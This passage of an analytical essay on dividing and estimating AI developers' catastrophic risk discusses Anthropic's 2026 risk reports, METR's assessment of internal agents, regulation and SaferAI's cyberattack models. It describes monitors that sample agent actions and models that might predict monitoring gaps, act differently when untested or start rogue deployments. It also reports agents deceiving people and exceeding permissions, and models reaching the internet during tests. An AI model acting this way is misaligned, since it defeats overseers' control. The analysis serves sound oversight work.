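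The criticism is of the argument, so the rating may still be correct. But the section was only about five pages long, compared with about 45 for sabotage, and its claim covered every field of research. A developer adding up its risks could not justify a figure near zero for a category if its reviewer found the supporting argument inadequate. It would have to use a wide range until it had better evidence.

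Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI contributions have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. By August, Anthropic had a test that asks models to diagnose problems from its own past research. An internal model called Model 2 solved 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would solve about 85%. It concluded that no model had crossed the threshold. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

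### The August formula

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report merged the two weapons categories and renamed the sabotage category "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It also specified what makes up the total risk in that category. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

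The formula covers Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use both models heavily. A company that divided its risk only among the products it sells would give Model 2 no share.

Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could influence a model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes do not count. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits it as follows:

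total risk = natural misalignment through the eight pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + engineered misalignment.

Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose, for example by planting training data, and natural otherwise. Anthropic calls the eight pathways "covered", and the risk from them has three parts:

covered risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment.

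Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across many kinds of input, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under narrow conditions that tests could miss. The two unknown parts include only severe misalignment, meaning misalignment that could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Other misalignment can be left out because, by definition, it cannot add to covered risk.

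Each part is then a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $20 billion of harm without safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent 95% of that harm. The flaw then contributes 0.1 × $20 billion × 0.05, or $100 million, in expected harm. Anthropic argued for the following judgements instead of filling in numbers like these.

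| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Examples exist, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic also judged the risk from other pathways to be low because it had thought carefully about what could go wrong, and the risk from engineered misalignment to be low because such misalignment would be hard to introduce undetected. It rated the whole category "low", up from "very low" in February. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz points out that the category's rating could not have been lower anyway, because Anthropic had already rated engineered misalignment, one part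 of the category, as low.

### Multiplying and adding the parts

Most of Anthropic's judgements depend on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If the claim is wrong, severe misalignment is more likely to exist unnoticed, and safeguards are more likely to fail to stop it. Because these two probabilities would rise together, multiplying their separate averages would understate the risk.

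For example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, the chance of severe misalignment is 10% and safeguards fail to prevent 90% of the harm. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1% and safeguards fail to prevent 10%. In either case, severe misalignment would cause $200 billion of harm without safeguards. On average, the chance of misalignment is 0.595% and safeguards fail to prevent 14% of the harm. Multiplying these averages by $200 billion gives an expected harm of $0.17 billion. Calculating the expected harm in each case and then averaging by probability gives $0.92 billion, more than five times as much.

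Adding the parts raises a different problem when a catastrophe needs more than one misaligned computation. One model might plant a backdoor in code, and a later model might exploit the backdoor. If the company knew about the misalignment in one model but not in the other, the harm could be counted under either known or unknown misalignment. The total is the same either way, but the company needs a rule for dividing it, as it would for the leaked password that only a customer's agent could use.

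The formula also doesn't divide risk among products or teams. Its parts separate misalignment by what the company knows about it, how widely it appears and whether someone caused it on purpose. An internal coding agent and a customer's agent could each contribute to every part. Suppose the invented developer's expected loss from loss of control, 0.11 billion a year, consisted of 0.02 billion from known misalignment, 0.03 billion from unknown pervasive misalignment and 0.06 billion from unknown context-dependent misalignment. A reader could not tell from those figures that 0.08 billion of the total came through the developer's internal agents.

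In principle, Anthropic could use the same definition to divide its total risk among deployments. The total is a sum over computations, and each computation runs in some deployment, so the company could group the computations by deployment. It would then need the probability, the harm and the unmitigated share for each deployment rather than company-wide averages, because safeguards and users differ between deployments.

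Anthropic did estimate some probabilities for new biological weapons: a 1–10% chance that a given group would try to make one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful group's weapon would be used. For the overall risk, it called 1 in 50 per decade a high estimate and mentioned estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the three probabilities together and then by ten groups gives exactly this range, so the result depends as much on the number of groups as on any of the probabilities.

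Anthropic wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It expected a new weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At its high estimate of a 0.2% chance a year, the expected damage would be at least twice as large as in the COVID-19 example. Only part of that damage would be due to Anthropic's models.

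### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can estimate its terms. He praises Anthropic for disclosing so much, including its own mistakes. But the arguments were weaker than he had expected, which made him less confident that the risk was low. He was inclined to call it medium.

He thinks the definition of misalignment leaves out too much. An AI agent can do great damage through carelessness or as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and he thinks most of what went wrong in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was damage of that kind. Anthropic can reasonably define a category narrowly, but then it has to count the excluded harm somewhere else. Otherwise a low rating for misalignment is little evidence of how much total risk agents pose.

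He also questions whether context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. A model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, which would affect few test results but could affect a great deal of real use. The evidence on covert capabilities is weaker for the same reason, because it comes largely from tests that a covertly capable model might recognise.

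Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to act many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would probably catch it at least once. One of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions by the company's most common coding agents. If this monitor recognised every bad action it checked, there would be a 75% chance that one bad action would go undetected, but only a 6% chance that ten would all go undetected. If a later filter wrongly discarded half of the alarms, the chance for all ten would rise to 26%. These figures assume that the model cannot predict which actions the monitor will check. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

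Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic had already failed to notice a large problem. In a set of cybersecurity tests, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. In August, it found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. That incident happened in January 2026, before the first risk report.

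He is even less convinced that Anthropic could mitigate pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. Some safeguards, such as denying a model access to sensitive systems, work without detection, so the claim that mitigation is "somewhat likely" is not absurd. But Anthropic would have to rely almost entirely on those safeguards.

His objection to the list of eight pathways matters most to anyone calculating total risk. A company that lists eight dangers and prepares for each learns little about how it would cope with a ninth. Success against the eight would be good evidence of that only if the company had built its defences without knowing what was listed. The "other pathways" part of the formula therefore has the weakest support, and a failure in Anthropic's biological safeguards shows how much a list can leave out.

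### The contractors who were on no list

Like other developers, Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results in training. These people work on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

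The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but their vetting often would not have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

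Afterwards, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

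The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic said that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access he needed, and his questions would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been genuine attempts to obtain a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all.

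In February Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In its report it treated Opus 4.6 as having ASL-3 safeguards, but tens of thousands of people could use Anthropic's models without the classifiers those safeguards include. In August it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

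The contractors were neither customers nor employees, so a list of products would not have included them. Checking that the shares add up to 100% cannot reveal a missing unit. If the invented developer had a feedback platform with an expected loss of 0.05 billion dollars a year and forgot to list it, the shares of chat, the API agents and the internal agents would still add up to 100% of 0.35 billion dollars. The true total would be 0.40 billion.

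A developer would do better to list every account, key and setting through which anyone can reach a model, rather than start from its products, and record which safeguards apply to each. At Anthropic, such a list might also have revealed a second problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within hours of an outside tip in April 2026. A developer could also set aside part of its risk budget for deployments it has not yet found, although it would have little basis for choosing the amount.

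Outside reviewers might find such gaps too. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic did give an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and ask it to check a draft. The 24-minute review described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. But a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, especially for judging whether that developer's models are safe.

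### Judging a developer by what it adds

Anthropic assesses two kinds of risk for each category. Marginal risk, in the AI-policy sense, is the risk Anthropic adds to that from other developers. Industry-wide risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two can differ enormously, and neither is Anthropic's own total risk.

If five developers' models each gave a terrorist the same help with a pathogen, each developer's marginal risk would be zero, as with the two products that could each supply the same instructions. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.5% if at least one of the five models is available and 0.1% if none is. Together the developers add 0.4 percentage points, and a Shapley allocation would assign 0.08 points to each.

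The gap is much smaller for accidents inside a company. If each developer's internal agents have their own 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, shutting down one developer removes its 0.1% regardless of what the others do. A low marginal risk is therefore most likely to mislead for misuse, where an attacker can choose among suppliers.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This argument has some merit, because a decision to launch or withdraw a model should depend on what that decision would change.

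But every developer can make the same argument. In the pathogen example, all five could truthfully report that they add nothing, and the risk would remain. A developer's marginal risk also depends on its rivals, and is lower when they are less careful. If the other four made their models safe, the fifth's marginal risk would rise from zero to 0.4 points, even though its own model hadn't changed.

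Marginal risk is also hard to measure because a developer influences its rivals. Other companies train their models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their research and learn from Anthropic's discoveries. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the industry, and Mowshowitz adds that competitors work harder when they fall behind. A proper estimate would compare the present world with one in which Anthropic had never had these effects. An estimate that removed Anthropic's models but left everyone else unchanged would be too low.

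Reporting both figures, as Anthropic does, is better than reporting either alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the aim as candour about models that pose a real risk even when they add little to the risk from others. But candour does not make anyone reduce the shared risk. Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge all the leading developers' safety arguments.

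## Risk from a developer's internal use of its own models

In early 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their own companies. Customers never see this internal use, but any division of a developer's risk should count it separately because it often involves the developer's most capable model and can affect every later product.

### No revenue, but the newest models

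Internal agents earn no revenue, but a developer can still put a price on their work. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), valued its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices it charges API customers. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day and the top tenth used at least $23,000 each, so the average was at least $3,260. At that average, 1,000 researchers would use more than $800 million worth in 250 working days. Valued this way, internal use would add about $285 million to Chatwell's token reserve at his 35% rate, instead of nothing.

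A developer's staff also tend to get its best models first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The gap can be much longer. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November.

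Internal agents can also damage future products, because they help write the code and prepare the data that go into those products. The invented developer's table assigns its internal agents 0.11 billion dollars a year, the expected harm that occurs through them. If their mistakes in training the model account for half the chance of the shared flaw, withdrawing the agents would remove that 0.11 billion and also half of the 0.14 billion in expected harm that the flaw causes through chat and the API agents. Their incremental contribution would therefore be 0.18 billion, more than half of the company's total.

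### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, presents its findings for 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

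METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular model, and planned to repeat the assessments periodically, regardless of model releases. It argued in its *Progress Report* (2026) that this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than examining one model when it goes on sale. The argument is convincing for internal agents, since the danger begins when staff start using a model. An assessment of Mythos Preview at its announcement would have come at least six weeks late. The argument is weaker for customer misuse, which cannot begin until customers have access to the model.

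In the report, METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

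On means, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

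These findings describe what was plausible, which is not enough for a developer to calculate the share of its risk that comes from internal use. A small rogue deployment might do no harm, so the developer would have to estimate how often one would start, how likely it would be to grow and how much damage it could then do. The developer would also have to add the risk from other dangers of internal use, such as an employee misusing a model or a thief stealing its weights.

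The public findings also cover the four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. If each company had a 1% yearly chance of a rogue deployment, the chance of at least one among the four would be about 4%. It would also be 4% if one company had a 4% chance and the others had none. The public conclusion could be the same in both cases, but a regulator that could see the separate figures would be able to single out a company to inspect only in the second case.

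### What METR could not see or publish

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. Any participant could leave silently before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn. Companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

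METR needs good relationships with the companies it assesses, and it wrote that this had affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it depends on developers for access to their models.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies appears to have come out by December. In November, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company and a narrower question. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If internal agents have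 become that much more useful, a finding from March is a poor guide to their risk in December.

METR had extensive access for the November assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

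In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it removed nothing. More access makes METR's judgement better informed, but may also make it harder for outsiders to check.

### The unit that each law uses

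California, New York and the European Union all have rules that cover internal use, but they divide a developer's activities differently.

| Rules | What the developer assesses | When it reports | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each new frontier model it releases | By the time of release | The public | In force since January 2026 |
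| California's SB 53 | Internal use of its frontier models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State emergency office, in confidence | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two units | Much the same | The public, and a state office in confidence | Enforcement begins in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Each model with systemic risk | Before it goes on the market, with later updates | EU AI Office | Voluntary, but the underlying legal duties have applied since August 2025 |

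The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin explains in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Under this law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, so it does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use.

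The developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose their internal risk assessments, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Outsiders can therefore read about the risk from the products but cannot compare it with the risk from internal use.

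SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If one flaw caused 20 separate incidents that each did $900 million in damage, the total would be $18 billion, but no incident would reach the financial threshold.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. The new text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*, 2026), and enforcement starts in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). In New York, a developer will need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself. New York will also require developers to report a critical safety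 incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Quarterly reports can miss a model's first weeks of internal use. If reports are due every 13 weeks and staff use a model for six weeks before its announcement, there is a 54% chance that no report falls due in that time. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would suit internal use better than a fixed schedule. They also propose a single report format that would satisfy all three sets of rules. They would generally let developers focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, but an older model that has written far more of the company's code might matter just as much.

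The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) asks developers to report on each model with systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The report must describe how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. The developer must update the report if the model's use changes materially and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

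A model that never goes on sale may still fall under the EU rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. It is less clear whether the rules apply to a model that runs only on a developer's computers in California.

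The code also requires developers to judge whether the overall systemic risk from each model is acceptable, though they may express their estimates in words. This comes closer to a limit on total risk than anything in the two state laws. But developers judge each model separately, and they may submit a joint report only when they cannot explain how they handle one model's risks without referring to the others.

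All three approaches leave open how to count harm that crosses from one unit to another. Suppose an internal model plants a flaw in the model behind a chat product. In California, the developer could describe the danger in its confidential summary, because the flaw came from internal use, or in the product's public report, because customers would trigger the harm. The total will be too high if the developer counts the danger in both, and too low if the staff who write each report assume the other one covers it.

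### Who should pay when research causes harm through a product?

The company also has to decide whose risk budget each risk counts against. Samwald and colleagues suggest making executives, such as the head of research and the head of product, responsible for the risks their own parts of the business create. But if research introduces a flaw that causes harm through a product a year later, each of them can blame the other.

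Suppose the invented developer's research division runs the internal agents, and the agents' work is the source of the shared flaw. The flaw's expected harm is $200 million a year. Of that, $60 million occurs through the internal agents, and the research division should bear it. The other $140 million occurs through products: $40 million through chat and $100 million through the API agents.

Research could halve the chance of the flaw by checking its agents' work more carefully, at a cost of $50 million a year. The API team could halve the damage the flaw does through the API with a safeguard that costs $10 million. The extra checking alone would save $100 million, and the safeguard alone would save $50 million. Together they would save $125 million for $60 million, so the company should pay for both. The table shows how much each measure alone would reduce the charge to the manager who pays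 for it.

| Who bears the $140 million | Research saves from the check ($m) | API team saves from the safeguard ($m) | What the managers buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The products | 30 | 50 | Safeguard only |
| Research | 100 | 0 | Check only |
| A shared account | 30 | 0 | Neither |
| Research and the products, half each | 65 | 25 | Both |
| Research and the products, each in full | 100 | 50 | Both |

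Charging the products gives their managers a reason to test a new model before they adopt it. But research would get only $30 million of the $100 million that its check saves. The other $70 million would go to the chat and API teams, so they could offer to pay for the check, but only if they knew enough about the research to realise it was worth buying.

Charging research encourages it to prevent the flaw but gives the API team no reason to limit the damage. Research would also pay for decisions it did not make. If the API product's customers and the harm through it both doubled, research's charge would rise by $100 million. If the company charged research only after someone found a flaw, researchers would have a reason not to look for one. It would be better to base the charge on risk estimated before anyone finds a flaw, and not to raise it when a team reports its own mistake.

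A shared account avoids an argument over blame, but it leaves neither manager with enough reason to act. It can work only if someone controls the account and has money to spend on prevention. Samwald and colleagues recommend that an executive who runs neither research nor products, such as a chief risk officer, monitor the company's risks. That executive could compare the total savings and buy both measures.

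The Shapley value splits the charge equally when a harm requires both units. An equal split works here because both measures are cheap. If the check cost $70 million, it would still be worth buying, but the research unit would save at most $65 million and so would not buy it.

Charging research and the products in full would show each manager everything a safety measure saves. But the charges would add up to $340 million for a flaw with an expected harm of $200 million, so the company could not use them to divide its total risk. It could use the full charges for decisions about safety and divide the risk separately for reporting. The simplest way to divide it would be to record harm under the product through which it occurs, because the company will often know which product was involved long before it knows the cause.

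After a real incident, charging by cause depends on records. The EU code asks for a root cause analysis of each serious incident, and warns that the relevant information is often scattered or lost by the time the developer learns of it. Charging untraceable flaws to research by default would give research a reason to keep good records, since they might show that a flaw began elsewhere, whereas charging those flaws to the products would reward research for keeping poor ones.

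Research also earns no revenue, so the company would have to pay the charge from its budget for staff or computing power. A small charge might change little. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Researchers who value their agents that highly would probably pay a modest charge and carry on as before, so a developer that wanted less risk from internal use might need to set a firm limit on what the agents may do.

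## Estimating the numbers: models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

All the calculations for the invented developer used made-up probabilities and losses. A real developer would have to estimate them with almost no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because criminals already carry out thousands every year and some victims report their losses.

SaferAI has tried to turn this evidence into numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps:

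1. Choose a few representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the yearly loss if attackers had no useful AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could pass those tests.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

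### One attack in detail

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. The lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The team kept nine, leaving out those that were unrealistic, repetitive or unlikely to change much with AI.

In one of the nine, a gang of about ten people holds a fairly small company to ransom. The gang breaks in through a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet, copies the company's files and then encrypts them so that the company can't use them. The expected yearly loss worldwide is

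gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × loss per successful attack.

Without AI, Murray and colleagues put this at 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

The calculation of the number of gangs started with an estimated 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from larger criminal organisations. About 200 of these were assumed to be gangs of the right size, and 40% of those were assumed to attack companies of the right size. Of the remaining gangs, 40% were assumed to both steal and encrypt files, and 29% of those were assumed to break in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

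They estimated a gang's yearly attempts in three ways, getting 150 from its working time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income it would need to keep going. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The resulting number of successes fits the historical evidence poorly. They cite three or four successful attacks per person per year, which would be about 35 for a gang of ten, but in their model a gang succeeds only about 13 times a year.

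They estimated the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They gave the gang a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, a 65% chance of spreading through the company's network and an 80% chance of disabling its files. Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, and the chance of that is 6.4%.

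The loss per attack is $650,000 for recovery plus an expected ransom of $165,000, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000.

Multiplying the most likely values can understate the average loss, because several factors could be far above their most likely value but not nearly as far below it. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team used a distribution whose mean is

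(a + 4m + b)/6,

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. With values of 1, 10 and 40, the mean number of gangs is 13.5. Doing the same for attempts, ransoms and recovery costs raises the expected loss from $102 million to about $182 million. (This treats the ends of the published ranges as absolute limits and keeps the chance of success at 6.4%.)

### From test scores to probabilities

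Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change these factors, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and chose five from across the range.

For each task, experts imagined an AI model that could reliably solve it and every easier task but usually failed at harder ones. They estimated how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

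Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to consider up to 50 combinations in each round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

Human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI in only this scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These errors compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the loss per attack were each 70% too low, the total would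 be less than 3% of the correct figure. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. Taking all the values from the same expert each time preserves the tendency of some experts to be pessimistic about every factor.

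The ranges were wide even for the simulated experts. For the AI of October 2025, their most likely value for a gang's chance of breaking in was about 66%, but the middle 90% of the draws ran from 18% to 93%. Their most likely number of gangs was 12, with a range from 4 to 58. For AI able to solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks, the most likely values rose to 77% and 18 gangs.

### Results for nine attacks

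The table shows how expected losses changed when attackers had the AI of October 2025. Attacker levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attack | Attacker's level | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and false invoices | 1 | Largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Increase |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Increase |
| Flooding a website with traffic | 3 | Increase |
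| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Increase |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Increase |
| Espionage | 5 | Decrease |

Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. They also used Shapley values to divide each change in losses among the four factors. Because the factors are multiplied together, the researchers took logarithms, so that each factor's share doesn't depend on the order in which the factors are considered. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their chance of success by half, losses would triple. The number of attackers would account for log 2/log 3, or 63%, of the change, and the chance of success for 37%. No single factor was the most important in all nine scenarios.

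The two decreases may come partly from the method. In the simulated experts' estimates, AI could mislead or slow down some attackers, but the ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than in the estimates without AI. Narrowing the range for the number of gangs from 1–40 to 8–12 would lower the mean from 13.5 to 10, even if the most likely value stayed at 10. An apparent benefit of AI could therefore reflect only a change in how the estimates expressed uncertainty.

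The large increase for phishing is also hard to interpret, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The team acknowledges this gap and advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

### Why the results don't give a product's share

None of the nine estimates is for a particular product. The October 2025 level of AI combines Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench with OpenAI Codex's score on BountyBench, so it doesn't describe any one company's model. The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, as if no safeguard worked.

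Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. A developer could also estimate what fraction of attackers would choose each of its products. Suppose AI would add $200 million a year to the losses from one kind of attack if every attacker had full access. If a tenth of the attackers chose the invented developer's API agents, and its safeguards failed to stop a quarter of those attackers, the API agents would account for $5 million a year. The developer would need good records of misuse to estimate either fraction.

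Another problem is that the results are average losses. The spread in the simulation reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average, not how much losses vary from year to year, so a developer couldn't use it to calculate expected shortfall. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling those disasters separately.

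That would be difficult for a disaster that has never happened, because the number of past attackers would be zero and AI would have nothing to multiply. A developer also couldn't find its total cyber risk by adding up the nine scenarios, because they cover only part of what attackers might do.

### A survey of 272 experts

For kinds of harm with even less data, a developer might ask experts about the whole outcome instead of each step. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely 24 AI risks were to cause various levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.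 Of the invented developer's four failures, only the shared flaw would be catastrophic by that standard.

In a scenario where organisations and governments continued as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. In a scenario where organisations took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts still gave all 24 more than a 5% chance. They gave five more than a 10% chance, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

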